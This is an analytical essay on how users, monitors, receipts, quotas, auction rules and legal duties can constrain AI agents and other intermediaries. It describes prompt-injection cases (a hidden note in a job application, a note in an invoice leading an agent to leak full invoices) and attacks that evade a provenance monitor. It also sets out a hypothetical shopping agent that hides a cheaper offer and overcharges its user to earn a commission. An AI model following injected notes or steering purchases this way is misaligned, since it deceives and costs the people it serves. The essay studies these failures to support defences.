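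In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application manipulated the agent screening candidates. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, although 75% had felt confident that they could recognize AI risks. Technical experts often did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its results. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are quick to verify.

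Giving users more information about the agent's work does not reliably improve their decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Accurate warnings can also fail, as when a user ticked the warning's checkbox and went ahead with a $50 million swap in March 2026.

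On 21 February 2025, attackers used a false display to steal about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept ether in a wallet that required several people's signatures, and its staff prepared transactions through a website run by the company Safe. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had altered the website's code. The signers saw a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the message they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet, which let the attackers take the ether.

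Bybit's signers were deceived about the content of the message, which is a different failure from discretion. They never agreed to hand over control. A better display might have prevented the Bybit loss, but it would not have helped the lunch user, who saw the real $199 price and accepted it. The wallet screen that shows a forwarding contract instead of the merchant also hides what the user is approving, though no attacker is involved.

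A signed record of an approval can't prove what the user understood. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a standard for receipts that prove somebody's key signed one exact action. The signer's software must generate its description from the action itself, not from text supplied separately. But Schrock states that a receipt doesn't prove that the signer understood the action, and that the basic check doesn't prove that the signer received an accurate description. An optional extension includes a hash of the display in the signed message, but even this can't prove that the right words appeared on the screen or that nobody had tampered with the signer's device.

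The receipt can also record the agent's stated reason for asking, in up to 280 characters. The human's signature then covers that reason, so an auditor can later compare it with the facts. The signature doesn't make the reason true, and including a reason gives the agent another chance to persuade the human.

### Two sensible permissions that lose money together

A user can understand and approve two actions without realizing what they allow together. Suppose ETH trades at $1,825. The user permits an executor to sell up to 10 ETH at $1,800 or more, and separately to buy up to 10 ETH at $1,850 or less. The executor buys the user's 10 ETH for $18,000 and sells them back for $18,500. The user ends up with the same 10 ETH and $500 less.

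Neither trade breaks its limit. The loss on each round trip is

quantity × (buying limit − selling limit)

whenever the buying limit is higher. If the permissions renew every day, the executor can take another $500 every day until the user notices or runs out of money. It only has to be the user's trading partner, or control whoever is.

The user may not notice the gap between the limits, because percentage tolerances create it automatically. An agent that may buy or sell within 1% of the market price can sell at $1,806.75 and buy back at $1,843.25. That costs the user $365 on 10 ETH, even though each trade looks close to the market price.

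Stockbrokers can do something similar by trading a customer's account too often to earn commissions, a practice known as churning. Each trade may be defensible, so the law looks at the series. In a US fraud case, the customer generally has to prove three things:

- The broker controlled the trading.
- The trading was excessive for the customer's goals.
- The broker intended to defraud the customer or recklessly disregarded their interests.

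Two ratios help show whether trading was excessive. Turnover is a year's purchases divided by the average value of the account, and a figure above six is a common warning sign. The cost-to-equity ratio is the year's trading costs divided by the same average value, which is the return the account must earn to break even. A common threshold is 20%. If the user in the example started with $40,000, the daily round trips would push both ratios past these thresholds within 15 days, even without scaling the ratios up to a full year.

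A broker can control a customer's account even if the customer approves every trade. Courts have found such control where customers routinely followed the broker's advice because they couldn't judge it themselves. By that reasoning, a long record of approvals from a tired user would be weak evidence that the user was in charge. Since 2020, a US rule, Regulation Best Interest, has also required brokers to have reason to believe that a series of recommended trades isn't excessive, whether or not they control the account. These rules apply to brokers, and applying them to the operator of an AI agent would be a further step.

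### Harmless steps towards a forbidden result

Separate steps can also produce something the user has explicitly forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

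Unlike the two ETH trades, this result violates the user's instructions. It is an authority gap created by checking each call separately.

The researchers showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests, with one of four approval screens. Some of the unsafe requests were suspicious on their own, and some were harmful only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
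| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Spelling out the combined effect added about 8 percentage points, but the study was too small to rule out that this made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the two most detailed screens. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a real user would normally see, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert.

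To spell out the combined effect, software has to keep track of where information came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the sources of every file. When the agent creates a new file z from inputs z₁ to z_k, the monitor applies the rule

sources(z) ⊇ sources(z₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(z_k)

so the new file inherits at least all the sources of its inputs. The report therefore still counts as derived from the full invoices after the agent has renamed or reformatted it. Before a risky action, the monitor compares its combined effect with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

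The monitor detected 69 of 80 test violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its memory of those steps, it detected only 16. When the monitor could block actions, runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The agents used small, older language models, and the attacks followed scripts. Attacks designed to get around the monitor reduced its detections from 69 to 60.

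### Limits on totals and sequences

A check that looks only at the current call can't stop the ETH round trips. The executor's possible gain depends on what the limits count:

| Limit added to the two price limits | What round trips can take |
| --- | --- |
| The user's ETH balance may not change by more than 10 ETH | $500 each time, as often as the executor likes |
| Purchases and sales may not exceed 20 ETH a day in total | $500 a day |
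| Purchases and sales may not exceed 20 ETH in total, with no renewal | $500 |
| Trades may not cost the user more than $100 a week compared with market prices | $100 a week |
| The buying limit must always be below every selling limit | Nothing |

The limit on the user's balance doesn't stop repeated round trips, because each one returns the balance to where it started. A limit on total trading works better because a sale doesn't cancel out a purchase. The $100 loss limit is closest to what the user cares about, but it needs a market price that the executor can't influence. Keeping every buying limit below every selling limit prevents the loss entirely, but it also blocks some legitimate trades, such as buying back ETH after its price has risen.

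Totals matter for approval thresholds too. An example policy in Schrock's draft requires two people to approve bank transfers over $100,000. If the threshold applies only to individual transfers, an agent could send $180,000 as three transfers of $60,000 without asking anyone. The threshold should apply to the total sent to one recipient over some period. An agent could still divide the money among several recipients, so the operator may also need a threshold for the total sent to all recipients.

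When an action needs two approvals, a dishonest system could also combine signatures from separate attempts. Suppose one manager approves a payment on Monday, but the request lapses. On Tuesday, only a different manager approves a new request for the same payment. The system could then present the two signatures together. Schrock's draft prevents this by putting the same random number in every message for one attempt and a different number in the next, so Monday's signature doesn't count toward Tuesday's request.

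Passing authority to other agents makes totals harder to enforce. Suppose an agent with a $500 quota under Mandato, the tool-call proxy, gives five other agents mandates that each allow $500. Each mandate is within the original limit, but together they allow $2,500 unless a single counter tracks all the agents' spending. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design question.

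A total also covers only the actions the system can observe. If the user lets one trading service sell ETH and another buy it, neither can detect a round trip between them. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar problem by hiding part of the agent's activity from their monitor, which then detected 51 of the 80 violations instead of 69. When the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

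## Rules that constrain an executor, and their proven limits

A price limit or a quota caps what an executor can take from a user. Other rules are meant to remove the executor's reason or opportunity to cheat, and researchers have proved what several of them can and can't achieve.

### Cheating that no single participant can detect

Suppose two buyers bid $10 and $5 in a second-price auction. The $10 bidder should win and pay $5, but a dishonest seller can read the bids, add a fake bid of $9 and charge the winner $9. The winner can't tell, because a real rival might have bid $9.

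In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Akbarpour and Li call a deviation from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under honest play. An auction is credible if the seller never expects to gain from a safe deviation. Bidders might catch the seller by comparing what they saw, but they often have no way to compare. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

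An intermediary can do the same without an auction. Suppose a shop asks $1,000 for the laptop and the agent tells the user the price is $1,150. If the user agrees, the agent pays the shop $1,000 and keeps $150. The user sees a plausible price, and the shop receives what it asked for. A checkout description signed by the shop, as in AP2, would expose this particular lie.

Akbarpour and Li prove a trilemma for sellers who want the highest expected revenue. Their auction can't combine a single sealed bid from each buyer, a guarantee that honest bidding is always a buyer's best strategy, and credibility. Each of the standard formats has two of these properties:

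| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so an invented bid can't raise the price. But buyers have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, they can stay in until the price reaches that value. The seller doesn't know buyers' values, so a fake bid may drive away the last real buyer. But ascending auctions take many rounds, which makes them too slow for online ads that must sell within milliseconds.

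The trilemma assumes that only the winner pays and that the seller communicates with each buyer privately. Buyers' valuations must also be independent and come from the same distribution, which has to meet a technical condition.

Public messages offer a way around it. Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2024), in *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, describe a two-round auction for a network on which anyone can send a message to everybody and nobody can block it:

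1. Each buyer broadcasts a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the bid without revealing it, and pays a deposit.
2. The auctioneer announces the end of the first round, and the buyers reveal their bids.
3. The auctioneer runs an ordinary second-price auction with the revealed bids.
4. Buyers who revealed their bids get their deposits back. Any other deposits go to the winner.

A seller can still enter fake bids, but only before seeing the real ones. Suppose it enters fakes of $9 and $12, and the real bids turn out to be $10 and $5. It reveals the $9 fake, which raises the price from $5 to $9. It has to hide the $12 fake, which would otherwise win, so it loses that deposit. If deposits are large enough, faking bids doesn't pay on average.

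The proof requires that extremely high valuations not be too common. It also requires that messages be broadcast, because an auctioneer who relays them instead can get one buyer to reveal a bid and then use it to set a fake bid against another buyer.

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even a first-price auction isn't always credible. In one of its examples, scaled up here, two buyers each value an item at $100 or $200 with equal probability. The seller's minimum price depends on a cost that only the seller knows. The seller tells the first buyer that the minimum is $100 and receives a bid of $167. It then tells the second buyer that the minimum is $200. If the second buyer refuses, the seller still has the $167 bid, so it earns about $183 on average. Announcing the minimum publicly or using an ascending auction would prevent this.

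Digital platforms can also change an offer after learning what a user would pay. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a platform that isn't bound by the bids it receives. In a first-price auction with two buyers, each bids half of what the item is worth to them. A platform that sees a $600 bid can therefore infer a value of $1,200 and offer the item for just under that amount, and the buyer has no better option than to accept. If the buyer had signed a limit of $600, the platform would at least need a new signature to charge more.

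### A rule for the order of trades

Ferreira and Parkes apply the same idea to block producers. Under a sequencing rule, the producer chooses which transactions go into the block but has to put them in an order that the rule permits. Anyone can check afterwards from the public ledger that the producer followed the rule. Order of arrival wouldn't work as the rule, because computers in different places receive transactions in different orders and nobody can prove which came first.

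Under any sequencing rule that doesn't use randomness, some set of orders from three users lets the producer make a risk-free profit by adding its own trades.

The proof uses a block with at least three identical purchases of two tokens each and the same number of identical sales of one token each. In every sequence, two of the sales have a higher average price than one of the purchases, so whoever owns those three orders makes a profit. The rule does not depend on who owns the orders, so the producer can own all three. Whether a randomized rule could prevent this is an open question.

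Ferreira and Parkes therefore aim to protect users' prices instead of eliminating the producer's profit. Their greedy sequencing rule works as follows for a pool of ETH and USDC:

1. Before each trade, compare the ETH in the pool with the amount at the start of the block.
2. If there is at least as much as at the start, the next trade must be a purchase of ETH.
3. If there is less, the next trade must be a sale of ETH.
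4. Once only purchases or only sales remain, the producer may arrange them freely.

When the pool has less ETH than at the start, ETH is more expensive, which suits sellers, and when it has more, ETH is cheaper, which suits buyers. The rule always picks the side that does at least as well as it would have at the start.

This stops the sandwich attack in the earlier example, where the attacker spends 10,126 USDC just before a user's purchase. The block contains the attacking producer's purchase, the user's purchase and the producer's sale.

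- The pool starts with 1,000 ETH, so a purchase must come first. The producer picks its own and receives 5.037 ETH.
- The pool now has 994.963 ETH, so a sale must come next. The only sale in the block is the producer's.
- The producer sells its 5.037 ETH and gets its 10,126 USDC back. The pool has 1,000 ETH again.
- The user buys at the undisturbed price and receives 9.901 ETH.

The producer gains nothing, and any trading fees would leave it with a loss.

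The executor could try to evade the rule by leaving its sale out of the block. Only purchases would then remain, so it could buy first and make the user pay more. But it would end the block holding ETH, and someone else might trade before it could sell. Ferreira and Parkes exclude attacks over several blocks by assuming that a different producer creates each one. That assumption matters because bots on Base have carried out sandwich attacks across blocks.

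The exact guarantee is that at least one of these statements is true for every user's order in the block:

- The user gets a price at least as good as if the order had been the only one in the block.
- The producer would have done at least as well without the order.

The next table applies the rule to the kind of block used in the impossibility proof, with purchases of 20 ETH and sales of 10 ETH in the same pool.

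| Trade | Actual USDC | USDC if the order were alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Producer buys 20 ETH | Pays 40,816 | |
| 2. Producer sells 10 ETH | Receives 20,614 | |
| 3. Ana sells 10 ETH | Receives 20,202 | 19,802 |
| 4. Ben buys 20 ETH | Pays 40,816 | 40,816 |
| 5. Producer sells 10 ETH | Receives 20,614 | |
| 6. Cleo buys 20 ETH | Pays 41,654 | 40,816 |

The producer makes 412 USDC without breaking the rule. Ana does better than she would have alone, and Ben does as well as he would have alone. Cleo pays more, but only because Ben also wanted ETH, and the producer gains nothing from including her.

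Without the producer's trades, however, Ana would have sold right after Ben's purchase and received 20,614 USDC. The producer's profit is exactly the difference between that amount and what she actually received. The guarantee protects the price a user would get alone, but not the better price they could get because of other users' orders.

*MEV Makes Everyone Happy under Greedy Sequencing Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a producer can quickly calculate its most profitable strategy under this rule if the pool charges no fees and both tokens have fixed outside prices. When the producer follows that strategy, every user's order goes through at a price at least as good as it would get alone.

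In the example, the producer could restore the starting price after each user's trade. It would make about 1,830 USDC if ETH were worth 2,000 USDC elsewhere, and Cleo would pay only 40,816 USDC. But Ana would receive 19,802 USDC, the least in any of these scenarios, so the outcome is good for everyone only when compared with each user trading alone.

When trades carry fees, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives users little protection, since a producer needs only a good strategy.

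The rule applies to a single pool with two tokens. A producer can still leave an order out and claim it never arrived, or profit from price differences between pools. Ferreira and Parkes suggest that a relay service could commit to the rule and process users' orders privately.

### Hidden orders and a single price

A network can also fix the order of transactions before anyone can read them. Users encrypt their transactions, and a committee whose members each hold part of the key decrypts them only after settling the order.

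Encryption stops an executor from placing trades around a particular order, unless enough committee members collude to read the order early. The executor can still delay or exclude transactions, and a bot that can predict an order from the user's habits can trade around it without reading it.

Other committees try to order transactions by arrival time, but their members' observations can form a cycle in which most receive A before B, most receive B before C, and most receive C before A. Li and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can create such cycles even if everyone else is honest.

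If everyone who trades a pair of tokens in a batch auction gets the same price, the sequence of trades is irrelevant, and an attacker who buys and sells in that batch makes nothing. *Affiliated AMMs and permissionless solving for uniform price batch auctions* adds that a single price leaves no room for an intermediary between buyers and sellers, but warns that it isn't enough on its own. Someone still chooses the price, the route and the orders that go into the batch. Ferreira and Parkes preferred sequential trading because batches add delay and computation.

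Batches also let a solver choose how to divide a surplus between users. Suppose it can get two users a combined $20 more than their limit prices require. It could give each of them $10, or give one $18 and the other $2. If the user who gets $18 is an associate of the solver, the other has lost $8 to extraction compared with an even split, even though both limits hold.

CoW has changed its auction to make this harder. *CIP-67* (Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing the batch auction with a "fair combinatorial auction", and Blockworks reports that CoW's token holders approved the change in May 2025. Solvers can now bid on single orders as well as on groups. The service rejects a group bid if it gives any order less than an available single bid would, then picks the combination of bids that is best for users overall. If single bids offer each of two users $10, the service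 rejects a group bid that offers them $30 and $4, even though its total is higher.

The single bids set the standard for this test. *Beyond batch auctions* explains that each solver can manipulate this standard with its own single bids if the single-order auctions use first-price rules. Even then, the mechanism guarantees every trader more than they would get from separate auctions for each order, like those of 1inch and UniswapX. Under second-price rules, no solver can manipulate the standard this way. But these rules rely more on the auctioneer's honesty, and according to Blockworks, services like 1inch and UniswapX generally choose the winner on a central server.

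### When a penalty deters cheating

Where a rule can't prevent abuse, a service can require executors to post a bond, money they lose if they misbehave. A bond doesn't remove any freedom, but it can make abusing one unprofitable. If an executor cares only about its average profit, a penalty deters it when

p × F ≥ G

where p is the probability of detection and punishment, F is the penalty and G is the executor's gain. The laptop agent's operator gains $60 by steering a purchase to the $1,150 shop. If users detect one such purchase in ten, the penalty must be at least $600. Having to repay the user's $150 loss would cost the operator only $15 on average, so it would still come out $45 ahead.

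The bond also has to cover every penalty the operator could face at once. An operator that steers 100 purchases before anyone notices gains $6,000, so a $600 bond would hardly deter it. But large penalties also hurt honest operators if the test for cheating makes mistakes. With a $600 penalty, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases would cost an honest operator $6 per purchase on average.

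### How CoW defines and enforces a fair price

CoW's token holders govern the service through CoW DAO, whose *Solver competition rules* distinguish three kinds of enforcement. The settlement contract enforces each user's limit price. The service's software checks other conditions and ranks the solvers' proposals. Token holders enforce fairness by voting on penalties, following an approach that *CIP-11* set out for previously unwritten rules.

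The main fairness test uses the Ethereum best bid and offer (EBBO), a benchmark modelled on the National Best Bid and Offer in US stock trading, according to *Towards formalizing EBBO rules*. CoW DAO's *EBBO violations* sets out the procedure:

1. CoW's monitoring detects a suspicious trade, or somebody reports one within three months.
2. CoW's core team calculates what the user would have received from a reference route at one moment between the start of the auction and the settlement. The route may use only listed exchanges and listed intermediate tokens.
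3. If the user received less, the solver owes the difference. The solver may challenge the calculation once, within 72 hours, by naming a different moment.
4. If the solver doesn't pay within 72 hours, CoW bars it from the auctions. After another 72 hours, token holders vote on whether to take the money from its bond. If they vote against this, the solver may return.

*CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) proposed these steps after some users had received less than public exchanges offered, even though their limit prices were respected. It set no minimum size for a violation, because solvers could have aimed just below one.

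A solver that violates the rule normally repays only the shortfall. If its gain equals the shortfall, repayment deters cheating only when detection is certain. With an 80% chance of detection, the solver would keep a fifth of its gain on average. Losing future business is probably the stronger deterrent, since CoW can exclude solvers that systematically break the rules.

In 2025, a solver repeatedly combined users' orders with trades by pools linked to CoW and gave the pools money that should have gone to the users. CoW's monitoring raised alerts, but the core team was busy with other work and didn't investigate them in time.

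*Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* gives figures for one of these trades. The user received 29.64 cbBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The official reference route would have returned 25.97, so the trade passed the EBBO test. But a slightly more complicated route on Uniswap would have returned 29.67. The core team cited this second figure and CoW's separate ban on shifting money between orders when it demanded at least the difference, worth about 0.86 ETH. In several other cases, the solver repaid the full amount it had shifted.

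With a reference that low, a solver could have withheld up to 3.7 cbBTC from this user and still passed the EBBO test. The test also applies only to completed trades, so a solver wouldn't violate it by winning an auction and never delivering, which happened twice before the $50 million swap in March 2026.

Two solvers are known to have lost money from their bonds, but neither was penalized for unfair prices. *CIP-22* (Anna, 2023) proposed penalizing the solver Barter after hackers used it to take $166,183 in fees that CoW had collected, and token holders approved it. *CIP-55* describes a similar penalty for the solver GlueX after an exploit cost CoW $76,783 in 2024. GlueX repaid the bonding pool in full and later returned to the auctions. The proposal set this penalty equal to the loss because the incident was an accident, but suggested that future penalties might exceed the damage.

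### The offer an AI agent never recorded

Suppose the laptop agent finds offers of $1,000, $1,150 and $1,180, and the $1,150 shop will pay the agent's operator $60. The agent leaves the $1,000 offer out of its records and buys from the $1,150 shop.

This is a safe deviation in Akbarpour and Li's sense. The user's records show $1,150 as the best price, which would look normal if laptops were expensive that day. The $1,000 shop knows only that it didn't make a sale, which also happens when a rival is cheaper. Someone would have to compare the two accounts to discover the deviation.

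At least four measures can limit the agent's choice: a fixed selection rule, a record of the offers it considered, an independent quote, and a legal duty to the user. Other markets already use versions of these measures, but for shopping agents they are mostly proposals.

A selection rule might require the agent to buy the cheapest new machine from a shop with a rating of at least four stars. CoW's software already ranks solvers' proposals by a fixed score. Anyone with the list of offers could check the agent's choice, and the agent could no longer choose the $1,150 shop over a cheaper one on the list. But if the agent leaves the $1,000 offer off the list, $1,150 becomes the correct choice. A block producer has the same freedom to leave out an order under the greedy rule. A fixed rule also prevents the agent from using good judgment, such as paying $10 more for a much better returns policy.

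A record of the offers considered would let an auditor look for patterns, such as a preference for shops that pay commissions. The agent could sign the record so that nobody can alter it later, but a signature can't show that the record was complete when the agent signed it.

It would be safer to have someone else keep the record. A proxy between the agent and its tools, like the one Racioppi proposes, could save every shop's replies. The $1,000 offer would then be on file if it reached the agent through the proxy, but not if the agent never contacted that shop. Shops could also publish their offers directly, as buyers do in the broadcast auction of Chitra and colleagues, so that no agent could suppress them. This would work only for shops that take part.

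*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets for shared computing services, with a personal AI agent as one of the customers. In the paper's simulated networks, a dishonest market operator could use fake bids to raise its revenue by 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market creates.

They prove that public commitments and removing the operator's financial interest in the payments can each prevent this under certain conditions. Even a small ownership stake brings the incentive back. Neither remedy stops a supplier from hiding part of its capacity. Suppose a supplier that earns a share of the revenue can serve ten customers at $1 each. If it claims to have room for only eight and the price rises to $1.50, revenue increases from $10 to $12. Like the unrecorded offer, the hidden capacity escapes the market's rules,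 which apply only to what somebody reports. Lovén and colleagues show that a different payment rule can remove the supplier's incentive, but whoever sets the payments has to know the supplier's costs.

An independent quote doesn't depend on the agent's records. If a price-comparison service finds the same laptop for $1,020 at the time of the purchase, the user can ask why the agent paid $130 more. CoW's EBBO test works this way, and the cbBTC trade shows its weakness. If the comparison service covers only a few expensive shops, the agent will pass the test. The agent may also have a good reason for paying more, such as the cheaper shop being out of stock.

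Checking every purchase would be expensive, so an auditor could check a random sample and impose larger penalties. If the auditor checks one purchase in ten and catches 80% of the steered purchases it checks, a steered purchase has an 8% chance of being caught. The deterrence condition then requires a penalty of at least $750 for a $60 gain.

The law already imposes duties of this kind on some human intermediaries. US stockbrokers owe their customers best execution, which means they must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order and get a price as favorable as conditions allow. This duty covers the search as well as the final choice, so if it applied to the laptop agent, ignoring the $1,000 offer could be a violation even if the agent had never written the offer down.

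Brokers can face the same conflict of interest as the laptop agent, because trading firms may pay them for customers' orders. In December 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the broker Robinhood of misleading customers about such payments and failing to provide best execution. The SEC calculated that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million, even after subtracting their savings on commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. If a broker expected to gain $34.1 million, a $65 million penalty would deter it only if the chance of punishment were at least 52%.

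A broader duty of loyalty could apply outside finance. Under general US agency law, an agent must act for the benefit of the person it represents and may not profit from third parties through its position without that person's consent. This would forbid a secret $60 commission even if $1,150 were the best price available. It is less clear when the company behind an AI agent owes its users this duty, and the company could use its terms of service to ask for their consent to commissions.

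To enforce a legal duty, the user would also have to show that the $1,000 offer existed and that the agent saw it or should have found it. The shop's server logs might prove this, and a court could order the shop to hand them over. But few people would sue over $150, so a regulator or a large group of users would probably have to bring the case.
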